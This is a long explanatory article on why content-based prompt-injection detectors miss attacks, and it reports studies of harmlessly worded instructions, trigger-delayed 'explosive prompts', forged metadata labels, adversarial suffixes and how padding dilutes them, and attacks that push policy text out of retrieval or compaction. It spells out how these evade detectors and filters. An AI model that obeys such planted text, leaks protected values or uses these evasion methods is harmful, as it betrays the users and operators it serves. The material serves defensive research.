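# Why injection detectors that read content miss attacks that carry no instruction

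## What an injection detector reads, and where an application discards text

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that makes a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, depart from the task its user or operator set. The text can arrive in a web page, an email or a shared document, so its writer doesn't need access to the application. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes the weakness to the model receiving instructions and data through one channel, which lets anyone who controls some of the data try to give instructions. Telephone networks once had the same flaw. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes how callers could get free calls by playing a 2600 Hz tone into a payphone, because the exchange took its control signals from the same line that carried the voice.

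Many applications try to stop prompt injection with a content-based detector, which judges whether a piece of text is safe from the text alone. This can work when the harm is visible in the payload, the part of the input that the attacker wrote or altered. But applications also discard much of the text they handle, and an attacker can influence what is discarded.

### One request, from search to action

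Suppose a shop's support worker asks an AI assistant to check whether a customer may return a coffee machine and, if so, to refund the £340. Earlier in the conversation, a manager typed that refunds above £200 need her approval. The assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools, reads what they return and calls more tools until the task is done.

| Stage | Untrusted text that enters | Text that goes no further |
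|---|---|---|
| Search over policies, emails and web pages | The documents found | Every document below the cut-off rank |
| Detector | None | Passages it blocks |
| Prompt compressor | None | Words it scores as dispensable |
| Main model picks an action, a tool carries it out | The tool's output | None |
| Compaction of the conversation | None | Earlier messages, or details missing from their summary |

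The search compares the request with a store of documents and passes the k closest matches to the main model, where k is a small fixed number. If k is five, the model never receives the sixth-closest document, however relevant it is. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built such a system to classify network traffic. They assume an attacker who can add documents to the store, since these stores often take in outside feeds.

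A detector usually sits between the search and the main model. In the standard arrangement, which Biswas (2026) describes in *Confidently Wrong*, the detector scores each document, email or tool output, and the application uses that score to block the text or let it through. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) studies a version in which the detector receives a single string, without earlier requests or the main model's answer. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out that when documents are scored separately, an attack spread over several of them can look harmless in each. Biswas also cut every input to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Unless the application feeds long documents to the detector in pieces, the text after such a cut can reach the main model unchecked.

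The prompt compressor comes next, and it shortens the prompt to save time and money. Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, divide compressors into those that output vectors of numbers, which only a specially trained model can use, and those that output ordinary tokens, which any model can use. The token-based methods keep the tokens that some metric ranks as most relevant. Some also take the user's question into account, which Nagle and colleagues found helps a great deal. They grade a compressor on its rate, the length of the compressed prompt divided by the length of the original, and on its distortion, the distance between the resulting answer and the right one. Both are averages over many prompts, so a compressor that scores well can still delete the one sentence about coffee machines.

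The conversation grows with every tool result. When it nears the model's context limit, many agents compact it by replacing the earlier part with a summary or deleting it. The manager typed the £200 rule near the start, so it may be lost.

Search, compression and compaction are lossy steps, meaning that they pass on only part of the available text, even when nobody is attacking. Adversarial information loss is the extra loss that an attacker causes by steering one of these steps. A detector that blocks text is also a lossy step, because a harmless document that it blocks never reaches the model. Apurba and colleagues try to reduce this loss by moving suspicious documents down the ranking instead of deleting them, but a demoted document can still be lost when only the top k documents are kept.

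### Self-information and perplexity

Some detectors and some compressors rely on how improbable a text is under a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token's self-information is the negative logarithm of its probability. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and a token with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2023) uses self-information to decide which parts of a prompt to keep.

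Perplexity turns the average self-information of a whole text back into a more intuitive number. For a text of N tokens, with natural logarithms,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, they carry 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Fluent prose has lower perplexity than gibberish.

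### The main content-based detectors

A pattern list holds phrases and search templates typical of attacks, and the detector flags any text that matches one. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that lists are fast, and precise on attack wording that someone has already collected. Their speed can decide the choice at large scale. For the survey *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), researchers searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 known indicators because classifiers and full-text perplexity would have cost too much. They then checked every match by hand. In Shire and Kim's ordinary test set, everything that their short, hand-written list flagged was a real attack, but the list caught only 3.5% of the attacks. It also raised 337 false alarms on 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar topics. Shire and Kim meant the list as a minimal baseline, and a well-kept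 commercial list should catch more attacks. The false alarms are harder to fix because attacks share vocabulary with honest writing about them.

To build a trained classifier, developers typically take a small language model, such as DeBERTa, and train it further on thousands of texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. The classifier then outputs the probability that a new text is an attack. Rewording an attack is less likely to get it past a classifier than past a list, but the classifier may learn to flag the topics that attacks mention as well as the attacks themselves. Shire and Kim's best classifier flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of harmless prompts that touched on security or instructions, which came from public collections. In one training run, nearly a third of all their difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or more, so a small change in the cut-off would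 not have cleared them. Biswas found that classifiers already on the market also make the opposite error, passing some harmlessly worded attacks with near-certainty.

A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a limit. It is best suited to catching strings that a search program assembles token by token and that no person would write. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tests two versions, one that scores the whole text and one that scores it window by window. The windowed version can catch a short string that barely changes the score of the whole text. For example, a 1,000-token email that averages 2 bits a token has a perplexity of 4. Replacing 20 of its tokens with a strange string at 10 bits each raises the email's perplexity only to about 4.5, but a 20-token window over the string scores 1,024. Google's *Lessons from Defending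 Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the method did very well against unreadable strings but poorly against readable attacks, and that code, web addresses or mathematics may trigger false alarms.

A second language model can also act as judge. The application shows it the incoming text, asks whether the text is trying to redirect an assistant, and takes the reply as the verdict. Unlike a list, which matches words, a judge can weigh meaning. But NIST warns that model-based detectors may fail on the same inputs as the models they guard, and Biswas found that a judge missed the same behaviour-changing injections as the classifiers did. A judge also follows instructions, so the text it examines can include instructions aimed at the judge. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that well-developed attacks usually get past input screening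 in general, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

### Thresholds and errors

Most of these detectors return a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the application starts to block. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 harmless documents and 20 injected ones in a day. At a threshold of 0.9, it flags 100 of the harmless documents and 15 of the injected ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents it flags, is 100/10,000, or 1%. Its false-negative rate, the share of attacks it lets through, is 5/20, or 25%. At a threshold of 0.5, it might flag 400 harmless documents and 18 injected ones, which makes the rates 4% and 10%.

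Even at the stricter setting, 100 of the 115 flagged documents are harmless, because attacks are rare. Apurba and colleagues note the same problem in network security, where a false-positive rate of 1% means thousands of false alarms a day. Operators therefore want a low rate. As a careful operator would, Biswas set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of harmless prompts in a clean collection would cross it. Biswas then kept that threshold as the attacks changed.

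Both rates assume that somebody can label each text as an attack or as harmless. Chang and colleagues give an example where the text alone does not determine the label. A document contains a sentence telling the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, the agent should summarize the sentence rather than obey it.

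### Models trained to keep instructions and data apart

Another kind of defence changes the main model instead of classifying each text. StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, puts the developer's prompt and the outside data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and removes imitations of those tokens from the data. It then trains the model on many examples with stray instructions in the data part, so that the model learns to ignore them. After this training, hand-written attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. Attacks found by gradient-guided search, which uses the model's internals to find effective tokens, still succeeded 58% of the time on one Llama model, down from 97%.

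SecAlign, a later method, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same injected input so that it prefers the answer that does the user's task over the one that obeys the planted instruction. But Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that when every training injection came at the end of the data, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, a large Llama model trained that way completed 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 84.5% when the training injections were placed at varied positions.

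Stronger attacks still broke Meta-SecAlign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, attribute this to weak training attacks and to a training objective that keeps the model close to its undefended starting point even on injected inputs. They trained against stronger attacks and changed the objective so that the model imitates the undefended model's behaviour on the clean version of each input. With up to 800 attempts per task, attackers succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks with the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign.

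These methods classify text by where it appears, and they assume that the application already identifies which parts to trust. This is better than guessing from the wording, but it doesn't help when text never reaches the model. If compaction had dropped the manager's rule, a model that ignored every instruction in every document would still pay out the £340.

### Four meanings of "no instruction"

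People mean different things when they say that an attack "contains no instruction". Often they mean that its wording is harmless or declarative. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine staffing follow-up and mentions in passing that the assistant has authority to process employee records. The attack worked half the time in testing. The email contains nothing resembling an order to disregard earlier instructions, but it does tell the assistant to send an employee's details to an outside system.

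An attack can also be a bare false statement that asks for nothing. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) study police and laboratory work, where the suspect may have written the files that a model analyses. They point to DataSentinel, a detector that plants its own instruction and flags any input that overrides it. A false claim does not override the instruction, so DataSentinel does not flag it. Such claims do not always succeed. They cite an experiment in which planted comments asserting that code had passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Somebody who knew the facts and the user's task could read either a polite command or a false claim and object to it.

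Sometimes "no instruction" means that the text is unreadable. A person can't find a request in a string of mismatched word fragments, but the string directly affects the model that receives it, and removing it from the input prevents the harm.

A detector can also miss an attack because it reads the text differently from the model. An agent may be able to interpret a language or encoding that its detector cannot, as Chang and colleagues note, though the detector can still reject text for looking odd. Breitinger and colleagues describe the same gap between people and models, where an investigator cannot see white letters on a white page but the model receives them in the extracted text. The command is intact in these cases, but to find it, a detector must be able to read what the model reads.

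The remaining meaning covers text that causes other text to be removed. A document that matches the support worker's request closely enough to take fifth place in the search pushes the returns policy down to sixth. A long tool output triggers compaction, which removes the £200 rule. Such text may be accurate and well written, and it need not ask anyone to do anything. OpenAI's definition of prompt injection excludes these attacks because it requires instructions in outside content. The success test that Chen and colleagues use for SecPO also excludes them, because it checks whether the model completes the task in the injected instruction, and these attacks have no such task.

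Harmlessly worded text and disguised text may still carry a command, and an unreadable string still acts from inside the input, so a better detector has something to find in the payload. Only with removal does the harm lie outside the payload, in the difference between the text the application had and the text the model received. A detector placed after the search cannot restore the missing text, even by blocking the right document, because the search has already filled its five places without the returns policy.

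## Three released detectors tested on harmlessly worded injections

Suppose the support worker asks about a refund, and one of the five documents in the search results is a supplier's email about coffee machines. The email's last sentence politely asks for the answer in another language. This is an explicit command, though it has no alarming wording. Following it does no damage, but it is still a prompt injection because an outsider has changed what the assistant does. An outsider who can change the language of the answer may also be able to change something that costs the shop money.

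Biswas measured how often three detectors that anyone can download let such commands through. One is ProtectAI-v2, a classifier built on DeBERTa. The other two are versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Biswas ran all three as published, without retraining them.

### Miss rates at a frozen threshold

Biswas allowed each detector to flag at most 1% of 399 harmless prompts, which led to very low thresholds: 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. At a threshold of 0.004, the application blocks a text even if the detector estimates only a 0.5% chance of an attack.

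Biswas applied these thresholds unchanged to five test sets. The first contains injections typed directly as prompts, from the same collection as the 399 harmless prompts. The second contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules, often through role play. The third contains only harmless prompts that include words typical of attacks. For the other two, Biswas took emails and tables from BIPIA, a public benchmark, and added one instruction to the end of each. Some of these instructions insert scams or misinformation. The others are harmlessly worded requests to encode, reverse or translate the model's output or to replace words with emoji.

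| | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: direct injections | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Missed: jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Missed: harmful instruction in a document | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Missed: harmlessly worded instruction in a document | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Flagged: harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Flagged: harmless prompts with attack vocabulary | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

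The detectors catch most jailbreaks, but all three miss most of the harmlessly worded instructions. ProtectAI-v2 does worse than flagging documents at random, since it flags 31% of the documents that contain such an instruction and 40% of the documents that contain none.

AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, shows the same thing. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the harmlessly worded instructions, ProtectAI-v2 gets 0.42, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 gets 0.63 and the smaller one gets 0.59. With scores this low, no threshold separates attacks from harmless text well. When Biswas reset each threshold so that only 1% of the harmless BIPIA documents crossed it, the three detectors missed between 96% and 100% of the attacks.

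Unlike the other three, a fourth detector failed because its threshold was too high for this kind of document. Biswas asked a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whether each text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. At its frozen threshold, this judge missed 80.5% of the harmlessly worded instructions and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. But its AUROC was 0.91, meaning that it usually scored attacks higher than harmless texts. An operator with some labelled documents could lower the threshold in an afternoon, whereas the classifiers would need retraining.

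These rates may not hold for other inputs. The documents all come from one benchmark, and the instruction always came last. Half of the inputs whose length Biswas reports had 19 tokens or fewer, which is closer to the length of a sentence than a returns policy. The choice of what counts as an attack is also debatable. Biswas left out BIPIA's ordinary requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, because a detector may be right to pass them, but counted translation as an attack. Elsewhere, Biswas lists translating a response among the requests that a detector could reasonably pass.

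A missed attack matters only if the main model follows it. Biswas gave the 210 injected documents to two models to summarise, with no other defence, and 41% of the injections worked on one model and 43% on the other. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the injections that worked, and the smallest had missed at least 97%. Injections that a detector missed worked about as often as those it caught, so the detectors were no better at catching the ones that worked. The two target models were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision, so their results are weak evidence of how often a leading model of late 2026 would follow the same text, but the share of injections that a detector misses does not depend on the target model.

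### Confident misses and the calibration error that hides them

Biswas is mainly interested in how sure the detectors are when they are wrong. The severity S of a detector is the average of 1 − p over the attacks it missed, where p is the probability of an attack that the detector gave each one:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the set M of missed attacks.

If a detector misses three attacks and scores them 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, S is 0.998. In every test set with enough misses to measure S, it was between 0.99 and 1.00, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

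Much of this constancy is arithmetic. A missed attack has by definition scored below the threshold t, so S cannot fall below 1 − t. With t at 0.004, S has to be at least 0.996 whatever the detector does. Biswas acknowledges this and adds a more informative check. The missed attacks' average score is between about a half and a thirtieth of the threshold, so they do not cluster just under it. For an application that only blocks or passes, a confident miss does the same damage as a narrow one. The difference matters to an operator who hopes to catch the remaining attacks by lowering the threshold slightly or by sending doubtful cases to a person, because the detector does not score these attacks as doubtful.

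Developers usually check such scores with a calibration error. They sort the texts into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of attacks in it, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the texts. Suppose a detector gives the same score, 0.01, to 990 harmless texts and 10 attacks. The average score and the share of attacks are both 0.01, so the calibration error is zero, even though the detector does not separate attacks from harmless texts. If the developer computes the error on the 10 attacks alone, it is 0.99, because the right answer is always 1 and the score is always 0.01.

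Biswas proves in general that if a detector confidently misses m attacks among N texts, those misses add at most m/N to the pooled error, so their effect shrinks toward zero as harmless text is added. The clearest measured case is the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on harmful instructions in documents. Its pooled error over 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents was 0.062, which many audits would accept, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907.

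The high error on attacks means that they scored only 0.093 on average, but the detector still caught 78% of them because its threshold was 0.004. A detector with such an error gives scores that are unreliable as probabilities, but it can still rank attacks above harmless text, as this one usually did (AUROC 0.89).

### Harmful words or misplaced instructions

To find out why the detectors miss these attacks, Biswas independently varied whether the instruction was worded harmfully or harmlessly and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The table gives the average score for each combination.

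| Instruction | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless wording, alone | 0.523 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| Harmless wording, in a document | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Harmful wording, alone | 0.226 | 0.105 | 0.056 |
| Harmful wording, in a document | 0.086 | 0.072 | 0.012 |

An instruction to the model is normal in a user's prompt but suspicious in a supplier's email, so a detector that recognised injections by where they appear would score the same wording higher inside a document than on its own. In five of the six comparisons, the score is lower inside the document, and in the sixth it rises only from 0.001 to 0.005.

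Biswas concludes that the detectors are content-keyed, meaning that they score how harmful the words look, regardless of where the instruction appears. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 fits this description, because harmful wording raises its score many times over and moving the instruction into a document changes the score little. ProtectAI-v2 does not fit. When the instruction stands alone, it scores the harmless wording more than twice as high as the harmful wording, the reverse of what content-keying would produce. Its score for the harmless instruction also drops from 0.523 to 0.070 when that instruction is placed in a document.

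To test whether the added length caused the drop, Biswas surrounded the harmless instructions with up to 600 characters of either an ordinary document or meaningless padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI-v2's score was 0.007 in the ordinary document and 0.600 in the padding, so the drop comes from the normal text around the instruction rather than the length. This is a serious flaw in a detector meant for emails and web pages, where injections nearly always have normal text around them.

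Another result suggests that even Prompt-Guard-2 responds to familiar attack phrasing at least as much as to harm. Biswas added a sentence in typical attack vocabulary, addressed to the detector, to about 210 malicious texts. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 then caught 108 attacks that it had missed before, and ProtectAI-v2 caught 104. The added sentence made the texts sound more like textbook injections but did not make their payloads more harmful.

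Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for the smaller version, states that the models flag a prompt only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped the label because it found that objective "too broad to be useful". A polite request for a translation at the end of an email doesn't explicitly override anything, so by Meta's definition the detector is right to pass it. The 69% miss rate then measures the gap between what the detector is designed to catch and what the application needs it to catch. An operator who reads only that the product detects prompt injection is unlikely to notice this gap.

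ProtectAI-v2's average score in the table, 0.070, is above its threshold of 0.028, but a few high scores may be pulling up the average, so the miss rates are a better guide to how many attacks pass. Biswas, the study's only author, labels this experiment exploratory and asks for replication on other detectors and data. All three detectors fail to react to position, which makes that finding firmer than the explanation by harmful content, which rests mostly on one detector.

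### Instructions that wait for a trigger

Biswas did not retrain the detectors, so the results don't show whether the detectors could learn to catch the attacks they miss. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, did retrain theirs, but on a different kind of attack. An explosive prompt is an injected instruction that tells the agent to do something only when a later event occurs, such as the user thanking it. In the coffee machine case, the assistant would read the supplier's email, check the refund correctly and then carry out the planted action when the worker types "thanks".

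The delay makes the attack more effective against the main model. The researchers built 896 pairs of injections, with the same goal and surrounding document within each pair. One version gave the order directly, and the other made it conditional on a trigger. Every test had two turns, and the user's second message contained the trigger in both versions. Averaged over seven models, the agent carried out the harmful tool call in 2.4% of cases with the direct order and 16.5% with the conditional one. Grok-4.20 never followed the direct order but followed the conditional one 34.2% of the time, almost always after the trigger.

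Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to separate instructions from data, blocked every direct order but still carried out 11.8% of the explosive prompts, all at the trigger. By then, the planted instruction was part of the conversation history, and the newest message was a harmless one from the user.

Szczepaniak and colleagues then tested three detectors as released: Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard (a similar classifier) and PIShield, which reads the internal activity of a separate language model. In one passage they report that these caught at most 18.8% of the malicious texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but their detailed results do not match that figure. On a fixed set of documents, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7%, PIGuard 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%. On the tool outputs that agents received during the tests, which are longer and full of structured data, PIShield caught 56.6%, Prompt Guard 2 17.6% and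 PIGuard 1.2%. The detailed results therefore range from about 1% to 57%, and which detector looks best depends on the kind of text.

Part of the shortfall came from the thresholds. Prompt Guard 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 on the fixed documents, so it usually ranked explosive prompts above harmless text, but at its default threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 16.5% of the explosive prompts. The rest came from the training data, because no earlier collection of injections contained conditional ones. After retraining on generated examples, the detectors caught between 88% and 99% of the explosive prompts in the fixed documents, still at 1% false positives. In live tests, the attack succeeded 34.3% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1% with the retrained PIGuard.

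Even a very simple model learned the pattern. The researchers' own detector, DeFuse, represents words as fixed lists of numbers, separates attacks from harmless text with a linear boundary, and scores a document in overlapping windows of 15 words. It caught 99.6% of the explosive prompts in the fixed documents. Phrases that tie a command to a future event have recognisable wording, and few ordinary emails contain them.

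Windows have a cost in long documents, because one false alarm in any window flags the whole text. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless windows, it wrongly flags a document of N windows with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ,

assuming that the windows are independent. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so even at p = 0.01 the probability is 98%. An operator therefore has to adjust the threshold to the length of the document. Threshold trouble also showed up in the live tests, where DeFuse's scores bunched together at the top. With a target of 1% false positives, 25.8% of the explosive prompts still succeeded. With 5% allowed, 3.0% did.

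Retraining also led PIGuard to flag 39% of harmless Wikipedia text and Prompt Guard 2 to flag 47%, although both rarely flagged harmless text from the other sources. After one pass through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on Wikipedia text and caught 33% of the explosive prompts hidden in it. After three passes, it caught 76%, but the false alarms had appeared. Its overall score had still improved, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen the worse version. PIShield flagged only 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia text after retraining, perhaps because the researchers left the underlying language model unchanged and fitted just 4,097 parameters on top of it.

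### Labels that contain no command

*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (DACSI; Zhu, 2026) tested text that, unlike an explosive prompt, contains no order. Many applications paste retrieved documents into the prompt next to their own notes about source, status and permissions. An outsider can write similar notes inside a document, such as a label marking it as official or allowing its contents to be quoted exactly. The model may then treat the label as if the application had written it.

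In Zhu's tests, a document contained a made-up password or access key, the application told the model not to reveal exact values, and the user asked for the line containing the password or key. The conventional injections contained 3.25 command phrases on average, and the forged labels contained none. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the value in 20.5% of cases with the labels, 30.0% with the conventional injections, and none when the document had neither. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in only 1.2% of cases with the labels. GLM-4.7 disclosed it in almost all cases, but it often did so without any attack, so its results are weak evidence of the labels' effect.

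Zhu also tested two injection detectors, listed as DeepSeek and Gemini, on the attack texts. The DeepSeek detector flagged 72.9% of the conventional injections but only 2.0% of the forged labels. The Gemini detector flagged all of the conventional injections and 68.2% of the forged labels, so a text without command words can still be detected. But Zhu does not report how many honest documents the Gemini detector would flag, and honest documents are often labeled official or verified.

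The most useful experiment kept the claim of authority the same and changed where it appeared. DeepSeek V4 Pro disclosed the value in 25.0% of cases when the claim was in the document's own metadata, and in none when the document presented the same words as a quotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro Low disclosed the value in 87.0% of cases when the claim came from the application, and in none when it came from the document. For a model that behaves like Gemini, disclosure depends on the source of the claim, which a detector cannot identify from the words alone.

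The application knows which text came from the document, because it assembled the prompt. Zhu separated the application's text from the document's and stated that labels inside documents cannot change policy. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, this cut disclosure from 19.0% to 0.2% for forged labels and from 31.6% to 0.1% for conventional injections. A general warning was less reliable, and on Qwen3.5-397B average disclosure rose from 85.4% to 93.5% when Zhu added one. These results come from one author's tests, which used invented secrets and a user who asks for exact copying. The effect was weaker when the user wanted only a summary. Still, the separation takes little effort and does not rely on recognising the attack.

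### Misses that retraining can repair

Explosive prompts are the most favorable case for retraining because their distinguishing feature is in the text, harmless documents rarely share it, and detectors that had not been trained on it learned it from generated examples. What they learned also generalized somewhat beyond those examples. When Szczepaniak and colleagues trained DeFuse on 70% of their phrasings, triggers and payloads and tested it on combinations of the rest, it caught 88% of the attacks with 4.7% false positives. They did not test an attacker who rewords the condition in response to the detector, and they expect the gains to hold only for text similar to the training data.

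Harmlessly worded commands in documents are harder, though the judge's AUROC of 0.91 suggests that the necessary information is usually in the text. Biswas proposes training detectors to recognise an embedded instruction whatever its content. This faces the same difficulty that led Meta to drop its injection label, which is that manuals, invitations and work emails are full of instructions. A shop whose search covers only product descriptions could reasonably flag every sentence addressed to an AI assistant, but the same rule would block a lot of ordinary mail in a shared inbox. Meta's developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, therefore recommends further training on data from the application itself, which is probably the most useful kind of retraining.

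An operator who follows this advice should distrust the first test results. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on the internal activity of language models, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. One detector had an AUROC of 0.996 on test examples from the same collections. When Fomin tested on a collection left out of training, the figure fell to 0.912, and across four language models the loss was between 8 and 16.5 points. The detectors had partly learned to recognise the collections. Several collections contained only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the source was enough to get the answer right. Common remedies, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap. The false alarms on Wikipedia look like the same problem.

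False alarms are also hard to remove by retraining. Shire and Kim added harmless but suspicious-looking prompts to the training data, which nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts they had written in that style. On comparable prompts from public collections, most of the false alarms remained, and adding more such examples did not help. They found no threshold at which any detector they had trained reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 while raising false alarms on at most 10% of the public prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. They did not try training on examples from the public collections, which might work better.

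Retraining helps much less against forged labels, because an honest label and a forged one can be identical word for word. It cannot help against a plain false statement. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, gives the example of a planted note about how many Spotify playlists a user has. The note differs from a true one only in the number, so a detector would need a trusted count to compare it with, which labelled text cannot provide. Retraining also cannot help when an attack works by removing text, because the words that matter are no longer in what the detector scores.

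## Unreadable suffixes and the perplexity filter

Forged labels and false statements are readable, but the supplier's email could instead end in 20 tokens of word fragments, foreign syllables and stray punctuation. The support worker would probably take them for a formatting error, yet they could make the assistant much more likely to do what the attacker wants.

An optimised suffix is a string that a search program finds by repeatedly changing tokens and keeping the changes that raise the probability of a chosen output, such as the first words of a forbidden answer or a particular tool call. The search doesn't select for meaning, so the result is usually meaningless to a person.

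Zou and colleagues made the method widely known in 2023 as a way to jailbreak chatbots. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) describes how suffixes trained on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, so an attacker didn't need access to the target's internals. In 2024, the Imprompter attack used the same idea to make agents issue improper tool calls. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google's researchers planted machine-found suffixes in emails and calendar entries to make an undefended Gemini 2.0 send out private data. Finding one highly successful suffix cost less than $10.

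Some newer models resist these strings without any filter. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) ran Zou and colleagues' method against 13 models. It succeeded on 90% of harmful requests to Vicuna-13B but on none to gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Three other search-based attacks also never succeeded against gpt-oss-20b. The researchers mostly used default settings, so a more determined attacker might do better.

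The suffix has no topic, grammar or command for a classifier that judges meaning to assess. In a jailbreak, the classifier can still read the harmful request, which stands next to the suffix in plain words. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested LLaMA Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, on jailbreaks with optimised suffixes. The first version caught 85% of them and the second caught 67%. Some of the suffixes came from searches that also aimed to fool the guard. An injection in a supplier's email may not contain a harmful request, which leaves such a classifier with even less to judge.

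### Why the window matters

The same lack of meaning gives a perplexity filter a strong signal. Suppose the email has 200 ordinary tokens with 3 nats of self-information each (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms) and a 20-token suffix with 9 nats per token. The whole email then averages (200 × 3 + 20 × 9)/220 ≈ 3.55 nats per token.

| Text that the filter scores | Average self-information | Perplexity |
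|---|---|---|
| The email without the suffix | 3 nats | 20 |
| The email with the suffix | 3.55 nats | 35 |
| A 20-token window, half of it suffix | 6 nats | 403 |
| A 20-token window exactly over the suffix | 9 nats | 8,103 |

The suffix stands out only when the filter scores the text in windows. If those windows are fixed blocks, a boundary may split the suffix and reduce the highest score from 8,103 to 403. A window that moves one token at a time will at some point cover the suffix exactly.

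An attacker can also dilute the suffix on purpose. Mura and colleagues tested an attack that puts a fluent template of about 500 tokens in front of a suffix of about 25. With the figures above, the whole text would have a perplexity of only 27. When the filter averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on Mistral-7B, the same as with no filter. Averaging over a moving window of 10 tokens cut the success rate to zero on that model and to at most 3.1% on any of the 13 models. Mura and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts would cross it.

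That result also depended on which model computed the perplexity. Mura and colleagues used a separate Llama model for scoring, and the diluted attack succeeded 3% of the time. When Qwen-7B scored its own inputs, the attack succeeded 82% of the time. The main model's own probabilities therefore may not reliably flag unusual text, even though using them takes almost no extra compute.

### Detection rates on meaningless strings

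Perplexity filters caught nearly every suffix in early tests. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested harmful requests with 20-token suffixes attached, scoring them with five small models. The threshold was the highest perplexity among the same kind of requests without suffixes. The windowed filter caught every suffix, and the whole-text filter missed about 1% on one model and none on the others. The prompts were short, so they contained little ordinary text to lower the average perplexity.

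Alon and Kamfonas scored 1,407 attack prompts with GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of those prompts were very short, while each attack had a full request plus a long suffix. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. It caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks.

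Google's tests are closer to the supplier's email, because the filter scored retrieved emails. With a 20-token window, it caught 81% of the machine-found suffixes without flagging any harmless emails, and about 90% when allowed to flag 0.5% of them. It caught none of the readable attacks, so an attacker could use one of those instead. On Gemini 2.0, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time against a filter set to a 1% false-positive rate.

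### Ordinary text that looks improbable

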